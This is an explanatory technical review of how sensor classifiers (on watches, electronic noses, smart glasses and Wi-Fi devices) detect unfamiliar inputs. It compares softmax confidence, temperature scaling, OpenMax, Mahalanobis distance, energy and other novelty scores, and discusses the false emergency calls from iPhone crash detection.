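Multiplying an input by an increasing factor α moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot re-enter one it has left, and because there are finitely many, it eventually stays in one. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α increases, so the lead of the class with the highest rate grows without limit. If the rates are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the constants are zero, the leading class is ahead by 2 and 3 at α = 10, for a confidence of 0.84. At α = 50 it is ahead by 10 and 15, and the confidence is 0.99995. The words "almost every" exclude directions in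 which two classes tie for the highest rate.

Hein and colleagues note that a reject option based on the classifier's output can't catch these inputs. A 99% confidence threshold fails because confidence exceeds 99% for inputs far enough from the training data. Dividing the logits by a constant only moves the point where this happens farther away.

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values and accelerometer readings are bounded. To test whether the effect survives such bounds, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise until ordinary networks gave 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on other images. After the pixel values were clipped back to the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still got more than 95% confidence. These images were deliberately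 altered, though, and on the original noise the digit network's average confidence was only 46%. The theorem therefore shows that extreme confidence is possible, but not how often the inputs that produce it will occur in a deployed sensor's data.

A classifier can also answer confidently because an unknown activity closely resembles a known one. If rowing produces nearly the same features as cycling, the network will be confident for the same reason it is confident about real cycling. The digit network's average confidence was 0.99 on digits, 0.82 on handwritten letters and 0.65 on pictures of clothing. Letters look more like digits than clothing does, and they were harder to detect as unknown, with an AUROC of 0.88 compared with 0.97 for clothing.

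Hein and colleagues then trained another digit network to spread its confidence evenly across the classes when given noise, including noise altered to make the network as confident as possible. Average confidence on clothing fell to 0.24, but on letters it fell only to 0.75. Lowering confidence far from the training data thus did little to lower it on the unknowns most similar to that data. The clothing results also show that a network can be too confident about unknown inputs and still rank most of them below known ones, so softmax confidence still has some use.

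### Five withheld root pathogens

Softmax confidence ranked unknown inputs much less reliably in the electronic-nose study by Siwek and colleagues. They grew five root pathogens on germinating acorns and also measured an uninfected medium, for a total of six classes. Each class had five cultures, started on consecutive days, with three jars per culture. The sensors took 330 readings per class, about 22 per jar.

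In each experiment, they withheld one of five pathogens from training and used the other four and the medium as known classes. They split each known class's data into five consecutive blocks and tested on one block at a time, which gave 25 combinations of withheld pathogen and test block. The network reduced the fourteen sensor channels to five features, and a final layer turned these into five logits, one per known class. The network correctly labelled 98.6% of the test readings from known classes.

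The table compares four novelty scores computed from this network. Energy combines all the logits into one number, and Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features lie from the nearest known class, adjusted for the spread of the training data.

| Novelty score | Mean AUROC | Range across pathogens | Detection rate at about 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.567 | 0.107–0.926 | 33% |
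| Energy | 0.380 | 0.006–0.962 | 17% |
| OpenMax | 0.928 | 0.794–0.995 | 80% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.971 | 0.931–0.998 | 87% |

The softmax average of 0.567 is close to chance because it combines two opposite results. Softmax confidence worked reasonably well when the unknown was *Fusarium* (0.926), *Phytophthora* (0.822) or *Pythium* (0.760). For *Rhizoctonia* and *Cylindrocarpon*, the AUROC was 0.222 and 0.107, well below chance. In roughly nine comparisons out of ten, the network gave a reading from *Cylindrocarpon* higher confidence than a reading from a class it had trained on.

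*Cylindrocarpon* was also the pathogen that Mahalanobis distance separated best, with an AUROC of 0.998. Its readings were therefore unusually far from the known classes and still got very high confidence. The energy result of 0.006 means that these readings nearly always produced larger logits overall than known odours did. Given the theorem of Hein and colleagues, we would expect large logits far from the training data, although Siwek and colleagues did not test that explanation. Distance alone can't explain the high confidence, because *Fusarium* was almost as easy to separate by distance (0.984), yet the network's confidence usually dropped for it. One possible reason is the direction in which the readings differ from the known classes, because if an unknown odour raises two logits by similar amounts, neither class gets far ahead.

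All four scores come from the same network, so the good result for distance means that the features still contained the information needed to detect the unknowns. Softmax confidence did not reflect this information because it depends only on how far the highest logit is above the others. Not all classifiers become confident on unfamiliar odours. Siwek and colleagues trained a support vector machine and a random forest on the same readings, and their confidence scores gave AUROCs of 0.958 and 0.939. The support vector machine bases its output on similarity to training examples, measured by a function that falls towards zero with distance.

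The evidence is limited because the 25 combinations share most of their training data, so Siwek and colleagues count only the five withheld pathogens as independent. None of the differences they tested was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With five pairs, the two-sided form of their rank test can't produce a p-value below 0.0625, even if one score is better on all five. Distance did outperform softmax on all five pathogens, which is about as clear a result as a sample this small can give. But it outperformed OpenMax on only three, so the study gives little reason to prefer either distance or OpenMax over the other.

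The data file also does not record which culture each reading came from. Known test readings may share a culture, or even a jar, with training readings, which would make them look more familiar than readings from a new culture. This could have inflated the closed-set accuracy and the AUROC of the distance score.

### Why calibration does not repair the ranking

An obvious remedy for exaggerated confidence is to lower it. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *Temperature scaling*, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) popularized for neural networks, divides every logit by the same number, the temperature T, before softmax. With T = 4, logits of (8, 0, 0) become (2, 0, 0) and the confidence drops from 0.999 to 0.79. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy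 on labelled data kept out of training.

Temperature scaling divides the logits for every input, familiar or not, by the same number T, which is fitted on data containing only known classes. It can therefore correct the average confidence on walking, sitting and cycling, but T is chosen without any examples of unseen activities such as rowing. Dividing by T never changes the predicted class, and Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property.

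AUROC depends on the order of the scores, and temperature scaling changes that order little or not at all. With two known classes, the order stays the same because the highest probability depends only on the gap between the two logits. With three or more, some inputs can change places. For example, logits of (3, 0, 0) give a lower confidence than (2.5, 0, −10) at T = 1 (0.91 against 0.92), but a higher one at T = 0.2. Nothing makes these swaps favour known inputs over unknown ones.

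In *SECURE-AI*, for example, Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) took an existing network that labels recordings as "cough" or "not cough" and fitted a temperature of 8.57 on half of a public collection. On the other half, the gap between average confidence and accuracy shrank from 16.5 percentage points to 2.6. Precision, the share of reported coughs that were real, rose from 51% to 60%, but the share of real coughs detected fell from 83% to 70%.

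That trade came from the threshold for reporting a cough, which Solkhan and colleagues had also changed, from a probability of 0.70 to 0.54. For a two-class softmax, 0.54 at a temperature of 8.57 corresponds to 0.80 without temperature scaling, so raising the original threshold to 0.80 would have given the same decisions. A Mahalanobis distance computed from the network's features did add information, separating false coughs from real ones with an AUROC of 0.86.

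In the root-pathogen study, temperature scaling lowered the average AUROC slightly, from 0.567 to 0.529, and cut the detection rate at the chosen threshold from 33% to 7%. This may be because Siwek and colleagues chose T on the network's training data. As Mattei and Loureiro point out, if the classifier makes no mistakes on the data used for fitting, the best temperature is zero, and scaling makes overconfidence worse. The study does not report the fitted temperature, but the search allowed values down to 0.05. At that value every logit becomes 20 times larger, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the confidence to exactly 1 wherever the top logit originally led by about 2 or more. Most readings would then tie, which would fit the AUROCs of 0.489 to 0.616 across pathogens after scaling. The result is therefore a poor test of properly fitted temperature scaling, and the argument about order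 is a better reason to expect that scaling won't fix the problem.

A temperature fitted on held-out data can also be wrong for new conditions. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on one collection of chest X-rays and applied them to another. The fitted values were below 1, which raises confidence, and confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four settings tested.

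### Wrong labels without a warning

An unknown event that gets a confident label looks like any other entry in a health log. Solkhan and colleagues found that, before temperature scaling, unfamiliar sounds made up over 40% of the sounds their detector labelled as coughs. They listened to 186 of the false coughs that remained after temperature scaling and found that 61% were speech, mostly people reciting letters or counting, and 9% were silence. Cough frequency can rise several days before a chronic lung disease flares up, so a doctor looking at a week of counts could mistake a weekend of extra talking for such a rise. This risk is an inference from public recordings, because the study did not follow patients.

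The consequences are more immediate when a label triggers an action. In 2022 Apple added Crash Detection to the iPhone 14 and its newest watches. According to The Colorado Sun (2022), the feature uses the accelerometer, gyroscope, GPS, barometer and microphone to recognise a severe car crash, and Apple developed it with data from crash laboratories, real crashes and ordinary driving. When the device detects a crash, it sounds an alarm and calls the emergency services unless the user cancels within 20 seconds.

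Roller coasters soon set off the iPhone's crash detection. The University of Cincinnati's *WCPO* (2022), a summary of a local news report, counts 12 calls to one Ohio emergency centre in three weeks from iPhones whose owners were on rides at a single amusement park. That winter, the Colorado Sun reported 71 automated calls in one December weekend from four ski areas in Summit County, none of them for an emergency. Skiers often had the phone deep in a pocket and missed both the alarm and the dispatcher's return call, so deputies had to ask ski patrollers to check the location. Dispatchers heard a recorded message that the phone's owner "was in a severe car crash", with no indication of how likely this was.

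This case resembles the watch that labels rowing as cycling, except that the watch had no correct answer available. The crash detector could have correctly answered "no crash" for every skier who fell. It is unclear from the reports which kind of model Apple used, how confident it was, or whether its development data included any skiing. Some of the Colorado calls also came from a separate feature for detecting falls. Still, the reports show that movements outside the intended use triggered a specific, wrong label, which reached emergency dispatchers as fact. The feature also worked as intended in the same week as many of the false calls, when two phones alerted dispatchers in Vail to a real car crash.

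Apple told Colorado officials that it knew about the false calls, and told the Summit County sheriff in autumn 2022 that an update would reduce them. The sheriff saw no change and was still getting as many as 20 a day in December. In January 2023 Apple sent four employees to watch the county's dispatchers, according to a New York Times report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. A spokesman acknowledged that the features had called for help "in some specific scenarios" without a severe crash or fall, and said that Crash Detection and Fall Detection had helped to save several lives. Apple's *About iOS 16 Updates* lists "Crash Detection optimisations" in four releases, from iOS 16.1.2 to 16.4, without explaining what changed. Dispatchers were still complaining about false calls in February 2023, after the first two of those releases, according to MacRumors' *Apple responds to false crash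 detection report* (2023).

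## How does a system score how unfamiliar an input is?

To compute a novelty score, a system needs a record of what the known classes look like. The trained network's class outputs already contain a compressed record, and developers can add others, such as stored class averages or a second network. The choice affects how much memory the device needs, which unknown events it misses and how the score changes as sensors age.

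### Open space risk

In *Toward Open Set Recognition*, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues call the region far from the known data "open space". They point out that a linear support vector machine, which separates classes with a flat boundary, gives every input on one side the same label, however far away it is.

Let f(x) be 1 where a system accepts x as the class of interest and 0 elsewhere. Scheirer and colleagues define open space risk as

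R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx,

where S is a large ball around all the training examples of the class and O is the open space inside it. The risk is the fraction of the accepted region that lies in open space.

Suppose a watch uses a single feature, and its cycling examples all lie between 2 and 4. Values from 1 to 5 count as near the known data, and S runs from −100 to 100. A classifier that accepts everything above 1 as cycling accepts 99 units, of which 95 are open space, so its risk is 95/99, or about 0.96. A classifier that accepts only values from 1 to 6 has a risk of 0.2, because one of its five units is open space. If S grows tenfold, the first risk rises to 0.996 and the second stays at 0.2.

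A system could avoid open space risk by accepting almost nothing, so Scheirer and colleagues minimise that risk plus a multiple of the error on the training data. Their definition doesn't specify how to measure distance from the known data, or in which space. Bendale and Boult (2015) note both gaps in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* and argue for measuring distance in the network's features instead of in raw pixels.

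Open space risk measures how much of the volume a system accepts as known lies far from the known data, but unknown events may cluster right beside that data. A motion sensor with a very low open space risk could still mistake riding an elevator for standing.

### Scores from the class outputs

The cheapest novelty scores use only the logits z₁, …, z_K that the classifier has already computed:

- maximum softmax probability: s = 1 − max p_k;
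- maximum logit: s = −max z_k;
- energy: s = −log Σ exp(z_k).

The sum in the energy score runs over all known classes, and its logarithm, without the minus sign, is called log-sum-exp. The three scores treat the overall level of the logits differently:

| | Logits (2, 0, 0) | Logits (−8, −10, −10) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Maximum logit | 2 | −8 |
| Log-sum-exp | 2.24 | −7.76 |

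Softmax does not distinguish between these windows. The second window is far more novel by the other two scores, because none of its logits is high.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) shows that the logarithm of the highest softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus log-sum-exp. Both terms include the overall level of the logits, so the subtraction cancels it. In the table, 2 − 2.24 and −8 − (−7.76) both equal −0.24, so the highest softmax probability is e^(−0.24), or 0.79, in both cases. In the paper's example of two photographs, one known and one unknown, softmax confidence was 1.0 and 0.99, while log-sum-exp was 11.19 and 7.11.

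A high log-sum-exp indicates familiarity only if training has made it high for the known classes. Liu and colleagues argue that it does, because each training step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others. But adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, so the training loss doesn't fix the overall level of the logits, even for known classes. There are also no training examples from which to learn the level for an unknown activity such as rowing.

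Energy also differs from the maximum logit when several classes score well. Logits of (2, 2, 2) give a log-sum-exp of 3.10, while logits of (2, −10, −10) give 2.00. With energy, a window that matches three classes equally therefore scores as more familiar than one that matches a single class just as strongly. This is a drawback if an unknown activity shares features with several known ones.

In 2020 Liu and colleagues replaced softmax confidence with energy as the score in a network trained on ten classes of small photographs. With the threshold set to keep 95% of known images, the network accepted 33% of unknown images instead of 51%, although AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919. Energy has done less well in more recent tests on sensor data. Its average AUROC was lower than softmax's on the root pathogens, and it came last of six scores on smart glasses.

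These scores need no extra data or memory, and each takes only a few operations per window. All of them miss an unknown event that produces a large logit, either because it resembles a known class or because it lies far out in a direction where one logit keeps growing.

### OpenMax

OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced, adds an "unknown" class to the softmax output without training on any unknown examples. It works in five steps:

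1. For each known class, average the logits of the training examples that the network labels correctly. Bendale and Boult call the result the mean activation vector, and it serves as the centre of the class.
2. Measure how far each of those examples lies from the centre, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances (20 per class in the original). The Weibull is a standard model for extreme values.
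3. For a new input, take the classes with the highest logits (ten in the original) and use each class's Weibull curve to convert the input's distance from the centre into an outlier probability.
4. Reduce each of these logits in proportion to its outlier probability, most strongly for the top-ranked class. The sum of the removed amounts becomes the logit for "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to all K + 1 logits. Reject the input if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the best known class falls below a chosen minimum.

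The outlier probability at distance d is

W(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − a)/b)^c), for d above a,

where a, b and c come from the fit. With a = 3, b = 1 and c = 2, a distance of 3.3 gives 0.09 and a distance of 4.5 gives 0.89.

Suppose a window has logits (5, 1, 0), and for simplicity only the top class is adjusted. Ordinary softmax gives that class a probability of 0.98 whether the distance is 3.3 or 4.5. At 4.5, OpenMax moves 89% of the top logit to "unknown", leaving logits of about (0.5, 1, 0) for the known classes and 4.5 for "unknown". The probability of "unknown" is then 0.94, and the system rejects the window. At 3.3, OpenMax moves only about 0.4 from the top logit to "unknown", and the top class keeps a probability of 0.95.

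This arithmetic works as intended only for positive logits. With logits of (−8, −10, −10) and an outlier probability of 1 for the top class, the same calculation gives (0, −10, −10) for the known classes and −8 for "unknown". The top class then gets more than 99.9% of the probability, although the maximum logit would mark this window as very unusual.

Bendale and Boult prove that thresholding the probability of "unknown" limits open space risk. The guarantee applies in logit space, so it does not cover an unknown input that the network maps close to a class centre. They found that OpenMax was unlikely to reject unknown classes that differed only slightly from known ones, such as another species of shark, which is one reason the last step sets a minimum probability. Fitting the Weibull curve to more distances made the system reject more unknown images, but with more than 20, it also rejected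 too many known ones.

*C2T-OpenMax* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a weakness in the first two steps. The study identified Wi-Fi devices from recordings made at nine locations over about a year, and its training data included recordings altered to simulate other radio conditions. The network labelled some of these altered recordings correctly but with low confidence, and their logits lay far from the usual pattern. Such examples can move the class centre and stretch the tail of distances, so the system accepts more unknown devices.

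Zhang and colleagues fitted OpenMax only to training examples in which the correct device had a predicted probability above 80%. With twelve known devices and seven unknown ones, this raised AUROC from 0.902 to 0.975 without retraining the network. When they also trained the network to keep each device's features close together, AUROC reached 0.991.

Without these changes, OpenMax performed about as well as softmax confidence across eight groups of locations, with the share of inputs handled correctly differing by at most 1.3 percentage points. But OpenMax did far better than softmax on the root pathogens. Its benefit evidently depends on how tightly the training logits cluster around their centres, which developers can check before deployment.

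OpenMax stores one centre and one set of Weibull parameters per class, so its memory and computing needs grow with the number of classes. It also has several settings, which Bendale and Boult suggest tuning on training images plus a sample of unknown ones. A sensor developer may not have a sample of unknown inputs.

### Distances between features

Other scores measure distance in the features that the network computes before the logits. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes two common ones. The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the features of each known class form a bell-shaped cloud. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the k-th closest training example and assumes no particular shape.

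Siwek and colleagues compute the Mahalanobis score as

s(x) = min over k of (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k),

where h is the feature vector of x, μ_k is the average feature vector of class k, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how the features spread around their class averages. Directions in which known examples vary a lot count for less. Siwek and colleagues use one Σ for all classes, since a few hundred training examples give a more stable estimate together than class by class.

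Suppose a network computes two features, and four walking windows have the values (2, 0.5), (2, −0.5), (−2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5). Their average is (0, 0). The variance is 4 in the first feature and 0.25 in the second. Three new windows then get these scores:

| New window | Straight-line distance to the average | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Distance to second-nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
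| (3, 0) | 3 | 2.25 | 1.12 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 16 | 2.50 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2.06 |

The window at (0, 2) is closer to the average than the one at (3, 0), but its Mahalanobis score is seven times as high because walking varies little in the second feature. The window at (0, 0) shows a weakness of class averages. The four examples form two groups, perhaps slow and fast walking, and this window lies in the empty space between them. It is perfectly familiar by Mahalanobis distance but almost as unusual as (0, 2) by the nearest-neighbour score.

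The nearest-neighbour score needs more memory than the Mahalanobis score because the device has to keep the training features. For a network with 32 features and eight known classes, the Mahalanobis score needs about 800 stored numbers, or roughly 3 kilobytes. Keeping the features of 11,000 training windows would take about 350,000 numbers, or 1.4 megabytes. Developers can store only a subset, but they risk dropping rare normal examples.

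Speed seems to matter less. Siwek and colleagues timed their Mahalanobis score at under a millisecond per reading, though on a server processor, and their sensors need many seconds to settle.

They also tested a nearest-neighbour method on the root pathogens. Its average AUROC was 0.643, far below that of Mahalanobis distance, and they conclude that "a generic distance to neighbors is not enough". They describe the method as a classifier that weights ten neighbours by distance. If its novelty score was the winning class's share of those weights, ten neighbours from one class would give full confidence however far away they were. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well the distance to the k-th neighbour would work as a score.

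A distance measure can only detect differences that the features preserve. Training preserves differences that help separate the known classes, such as cycling and walking, but what distinguishes rowing from cycling may not be among them. If the network discards that difference, rowing windows land among the cycling windows and get a low unfamiliarity score from any distance measure.

### Six scores on smart glasses

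Cortese, Solbiati and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Set Recognition of Human Activities from Head-Mounted Inertial Sensor*, compared six scores on glasses with an accelerometer and a gyroscope in one arm. All six use the logits of the same small network. Besides the maximum logit, energy and OpenMax, they tested three that model where the training logits lie:

- The neighbour-distance ratio divides the distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class by the distance to the nearest example of any other class.
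- The Gaussian score fits one bell-shaped cloud to each class, adds up their densities at the new input, weighted by how common each class was in training, and takes minus the logarithm.
- Kernel density estimation does the same but builds each class's density from many small bell curves, one around each training example.

Cortese and colleagues withheld one activity at a time from training and always tested on a person who was also absent from the training data. The table gives the average AUROC over the withheld activities, nine in their own recordings and six in the public UCA-EHAR dataset.

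| Score | What the device must store | Own recordings | UCA-EHAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | Nothing extra | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Energy | Nothing extra | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Neighbour-distance ratio | Training logits | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Gaussian | Mean and covariance per class | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Kernel density | Training logits | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| OpenMax | Centre and Weibull fit per class | 0.80 | 0.82 |

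No score is best on both datasets. OpenMax leads on UCA-EHAR but comes fifth on the other dataset, where the maximum logit nearly matches kernel density without storing anything. With so few withheld activities, small differences between the leading scores mean little. The Gaussian score is a reasonable default for a device with little memory, since it is within about 0.01 of the best on both datasets and stores only a few numbers per class.

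Energy came last on both, well behind the maximum logit. The two scores differ only in that energy also counts the logits of the runner-up classes, so part of the reason may be that a withheld activity partly resembled several known ones. Cortese and colleagues report that when running was withheld, the network responded to it much as it did to walking and climbing stairs.

A system can also apply the same score repeatedly. Hi-OSCAR rejects inputs at successive levels of a hierarchy of activities, and other detectors accumulate scores over time.

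### Evidential networks

An evidential network replaces the softmax layer with one that estimates how much support the training data give to each class. Cotti and colleagues used this approach for Wi-Fi sensing. For each of the K activities the network produces a non-negative number e_k, called the evidence. From these numbers they compute

α_k = e_k + 1, S = Σ α_k, p_k = α_k / S, u = K / S.

The α_k are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how probable each possible set of class probabilities is. The p_k are its averages and serve as the class probabilities. The uncertainty u is the novelty score. It equals 1 when there is no evidence at all and falls towards 0 as the total grows. With three classes:

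| Evidence | Class probabilities | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| (10, 0, 0) | 0.85, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.23 |
| (100, 100, 100) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.01 |

Unlike the class probabilities, u distinguishes the first row from the last. But u does not flag the ambiguous window in the last row, even though the system cannot determine which activity that window shows.

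Cotti and colleagues did not use u directly, because normal levels of uncertainty differ between activities. For each new window, they find the share F of training windows with the same predicted activity that had a lower u. The score is

A = −log(2 × min(F, 1 − F)),

with an upper limit that depends on the number of training windows. A typical window, with F = 0.5, scores 0. Windows with F = 0.99 and F = 0.01 both score 3.9. The score treats unusually low uncertainty as suspicious because changed conditions can also make a network unusually confident.

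This score reached an average AUROC of 0.897 across eleven sets of recordings, compared with 0.662 for a softmax version of the same network. The positives were known activities under changed conditions, so this result does not show that evidence can be used to detect unknown activities. When a different person performed the activities, AUROC also varied by receiver position, from 0.97 at two positions to 0.69 at a third.

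An evidential network must be retrained with a different loss, but only on known classes, and it runs about as fast as an ordinary one. The main objection is that the evidence is an output of the network, and nothing in the formulas forces it to be low for rowing if rowing was not in the training data. The argument of Hein and colleagues about inputs far from the training data also applies. In a network built from rectified linear units, if the output behind one e_k keeps rising as an input moves away from that data, the total evidence grows without limit and u falls towards 0, so the system would be most certain about some of the least familiar inputs.

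### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input x into a short list of numbers and rebuilds an approximation x̂ from them. Developers train it on known classes only and use the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² as the novelty score. The reasoning, as Sun and Dong explain, is that a network generally rebuilds the kinds of input it was trained on better than those it has never seen.

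Some reconstruction methods also identify the class. One conditions the network on each known class in turn, rebuilds the input each time, and compares the reconstruction errors with a threshold. Another, class-specific semantic reconstruction, trains a separate autoencoder for each class and rebuilds the classifier's features instead of the raw input.

Plain reconstruction error is an imperfect measure of unfamiliarity because it also depends on how hard an input is to rebuild. Suppose an autoencoder always rebuilds movements 10% too small. A known running window with a peak of 20 m/s² has a squared error of 4 at the peak. An unknown, gentle stretch with a peak of 1 m/s² has a squared error of 0.01, so the familiar activity gets a novelty score 400 times as high. Dividing by the size of the signal would fix this example, but simple signals would still be easier to rebuild than complex ones.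 An autoencoder with too much capacity may also learn to copy almost anything, including unknown events.

Rebuilding features avoids part of this problem. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, one such method, class-specific semantic reconstruction, handled more inputs correctly than the original OpenMax in all eight groups of locations, by 0.2 to 9.7 percentage points. It needs more memory and computation on a small device, which has to store and run the autoencoders as well as the classifier, and the number of autoencoders grows with the number of classes.

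Some generative models estimate the probability density of an input directly, but Liu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that densities from deep generative models were unreliable for measuring unfamiliarity. They designed their energy score partly to avoid training such a model.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of classifiers that label the same input. If one network labels rowing as cycling with 95% confidence and another labels it as walking with 95% confidence, no class averages more than 50%, and a threshold on the highest average can flag the input as unknown. The method needs no examples of unknown activities, but it fails when all the classifiers confidently make the same mistake. Networks with the same design and training data often discard the same information, so shared mistakes are likely when an unknown activity closely resembles a known one.

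Ensemble members of different types are less likely to fail on the same inputs, but performance also depends on how the system combines their outputs. When Siwek and colleagues combined their neural network with a support vector machine, averaging the probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.952 on the root pathogens, while multiplying them gave 0.763.

Multiplying two classifiers' probabilities can let an overconfident one override the other. Suppose the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, and the support vector machine gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Multiplying and rescaling gives 0.998 and 0.002, which is almost the same as the network's output. Averaging gives 0.70 and 0.30, which keeps some of the uncertainty. Even averaging did slightly worse than the support vector machine alone.

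The usual objection to ensembles on wearables is that five networks take about five times the memory and computation of one. Cortese and colleagues left ensembles out of their comparison of lightweight scores, noting that the overhead may make them impractical for real-time use on these devices.

### Training with stand-in unknowns

Developers can also train the network on examples of what to reject. These may be real data from other classes or artificial data made by altering known inputs. In outlier exposure, training pushes the network towards equal softmax probabilities on these examples. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) contrasts this with Liu and colleagues' method, which creates a gap between the energies of known inputs and those of the examples to reject.

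Liu and colleagues choose two limits, m_in for known inputs and m_out for stand-ins, with m_out above m_in. They add this penalty to the usual loss, averaged over the training data:

max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²,

where E is the energy score, x_in is a known input and x_out is a stand-in. With limits of −10 and −4, a known window with energy −8 adds a penalty of 4 and a stand-in with energy −7 adds 9. Once known windows are below −10 and stand-ins above −4, the penalty is zero. Unlike ordinary training, this does fix the overall level of the logits.

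Training with stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs raised the average AUROC on the small photographs from 0.919 to 0.989. But Liu and colleagues drew their stand-ins from a collection of 80 million images, and a developer of gas sensors is unlikely to have anything comparable.

Siwek and colleagues instead generated artificial stand-ins for unknown odours. Each experiment used 80 points partway between the centres of known odours and 200 points beyond the known examples, 1.8 to 3 times as far from the class centre. They then trained a second network, with only 385 parameters, to tell these points from known odours. Requiring both this network's score and the Mahalanobis score to exceed their thresholds before flagging a reading lowered the false-alarm rate from about 5% to 0.8%, but also lowered the detection rate from 87.3% to 66.8%. These figures alone can't show that the second network helps,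 since a stricter threshold on the Mahalanobis score would also have lowered both rates.

Bendale and Boult object that nobody can train on every possible unknown. The benefit may not extend far beyond the stand-ins used in training, as Bisgin and colleagues found with their dog classifier. However, outlier exposure and the energy penalty require no extra computation once training is finished. They make most sense when developers know which unknown events to expect, such as the everyday sounds around a cough monitor.

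### What drift should break

All these scores compare new data with a reference that developers fixed before deployment. Temporal drift should harm the scores differently depending on that reference, and each prediction below can be tested in its own way.

OpenMax, the Gaussian score and Mahalanobis distance rely on fixed class centres. In the walking example, all four training windows have a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2. Suppose the sensor ages and the second feature rises by 1 for every input. Two of the walking windows now score 10, and the other two still score 2. An unknown activity moves from (0, −2) to (0, −1), and its score falls from 16 to 4. It now outscores only two of the walking windows instead of all four, so AUROC drops from 1 to 0.5.

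The direction of the shift matters. An unknown activity that started at (0, 2) moves to (0, 3) and scores 36, so AUROC stays at 1. But a threshold of 5, which caused no false alarms before the shift, now flags half of the walking windows as unknown.

In both cases, moving the stored centre up by 1 restores the original scores. If moved centres are the main problem in a real system, recalculating them from a few freshly labelled examples should restore most of the lost AUROC. If it does not, drift has probably mixed known and unknown features together. Siwek and colleagues suspect that moved centres explain why Mahalanobis distance, which had the highest average AUROC on the root pathogens, fell below softmax confidence on gas recordings spanning three years. They did not isolate the cause, and the difference was not statistically significant.

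The maximum logit and energy rely on a fixed score scale. Suppose an ageing sensor responds more weakly and every logit halves. The top logit then falls from 8 to 4 for a known odour and from 3 to 1.5 for an unknown one. The maximum logit still ranks the two correctly, but a system that rejects anything with a top logit below 5 now rejects both. With this kind of drift, AUROC should stay the same while false alarms rise, and resetting the threshold on recent known data should be enough. If some odours weaken more than others, the ranking should also get worse, and a new threshold won't fix that. The same risk applies to evidential scores that compare new uncertainties with those from training, as in the method of Cotti and colleagues.

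Nearest-neighbour and kernel density scores compare each input with a fixed reference set. Once walking data has drifted, its windows no longer have close neighbours in that set, so they should score as novel until someone adds recent examples. Autoencoders also depend on their training data, but they need retraining to include new examples. The members of an ensemble should disagree more on known inputs that have drifted, which would raise false alarms even if most of the predicted labels were still correct.

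A nearest-neighbour system is the easiest of these to update because it only has to store new examples. It is also easy to corrupt. If the device adds recent windows without checking their labels and some of them contain rowing, later rowing windows will have close neighbours and score as familiar.

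## How well are unseen activities detected before any drift?

With motion sensors, detection of unseen activities ranges from nearly perfect to worse than chance, even without drift. It depends mostly on which activity is missing from the training data and which similar ones remain there. In the two most detailed recent studies, AUROC averages between about 0.66 and 0.87, but for running it falls below 0.5 in both.

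### Withholding one activity at a time

The usual method is leave-one-activity-out testing. Suppose ten people have each recorded walking, sitting, cycling and rowing. A researcher trains a classifier on nine people's walking, sitting and cycling, then uses it to score all of the tenth person's windows, including rowing. Repeating this for every combination of person and held-out activity takes 40 training runs. Cortese and colleagues used this method for smart glasses. McCarthy and colleagues set aside two people at a time and repeated each run five times.

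Keeping the test person out of training matters because people have recognisable ways of moving. A classifier trained on someone's walking will recognise more of that person's walking than a stranger's. That training doesn't make an unseen activity, such as their rowing, look more familiar, so AUROC overstates how well the device would detect unseen activities in new customers.

### Early results from watches and smart rooms

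*Out-of-Distribution Detection of Human Activity Recognition with Smartwatch Inertial Sensors* (Boyer, Burns and Whyne, 2021) was one of the first broad comparisons of detection methods. Twenty healthy people wore a smartwatch during supervised shoulder exercises and then for at least three hours of unrelated activities, which served as the unknowns. Softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.77, depending on the network and the window length. OpenMax reached 0.92 with the better of two networks. The best result, 0.98, came from nearest-neighbour distances between simple statistics of each window, such as its median, variance and skewness.

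McCarthy and colleagues cite this study as evidence that state-of-the-art detectors are not effective on motion data. Their claim is fair for detectors that rely on a network's confidence, but it leaves out the nearest-neighbour result. Boyer and colleagues suspect that their networks learned features that distinguish the known exercises from each other but work poorly for anything else.

However, the nearest-neighbour figure may be too high. A new ten-second window started every second, so consecutive windows shared 90% of their measurements. The paper describes five equal-sized folds but does not mention keeping each person's data in one fold. If consecutive windows fell into different folds, many known test windows had a near copy in the training data, which would help a nearest-neighbour score more than any other.

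On a second dataset in the study, Boyer and colleagues first treated cycling, jumping and raising the arms as unknown. When they moved cycling alone to the known classes, the AUROC of softmax confidence rose from 0.60 to 0.86, while that of the nearest-neighbour score rose only from 0.90 to 0.92.
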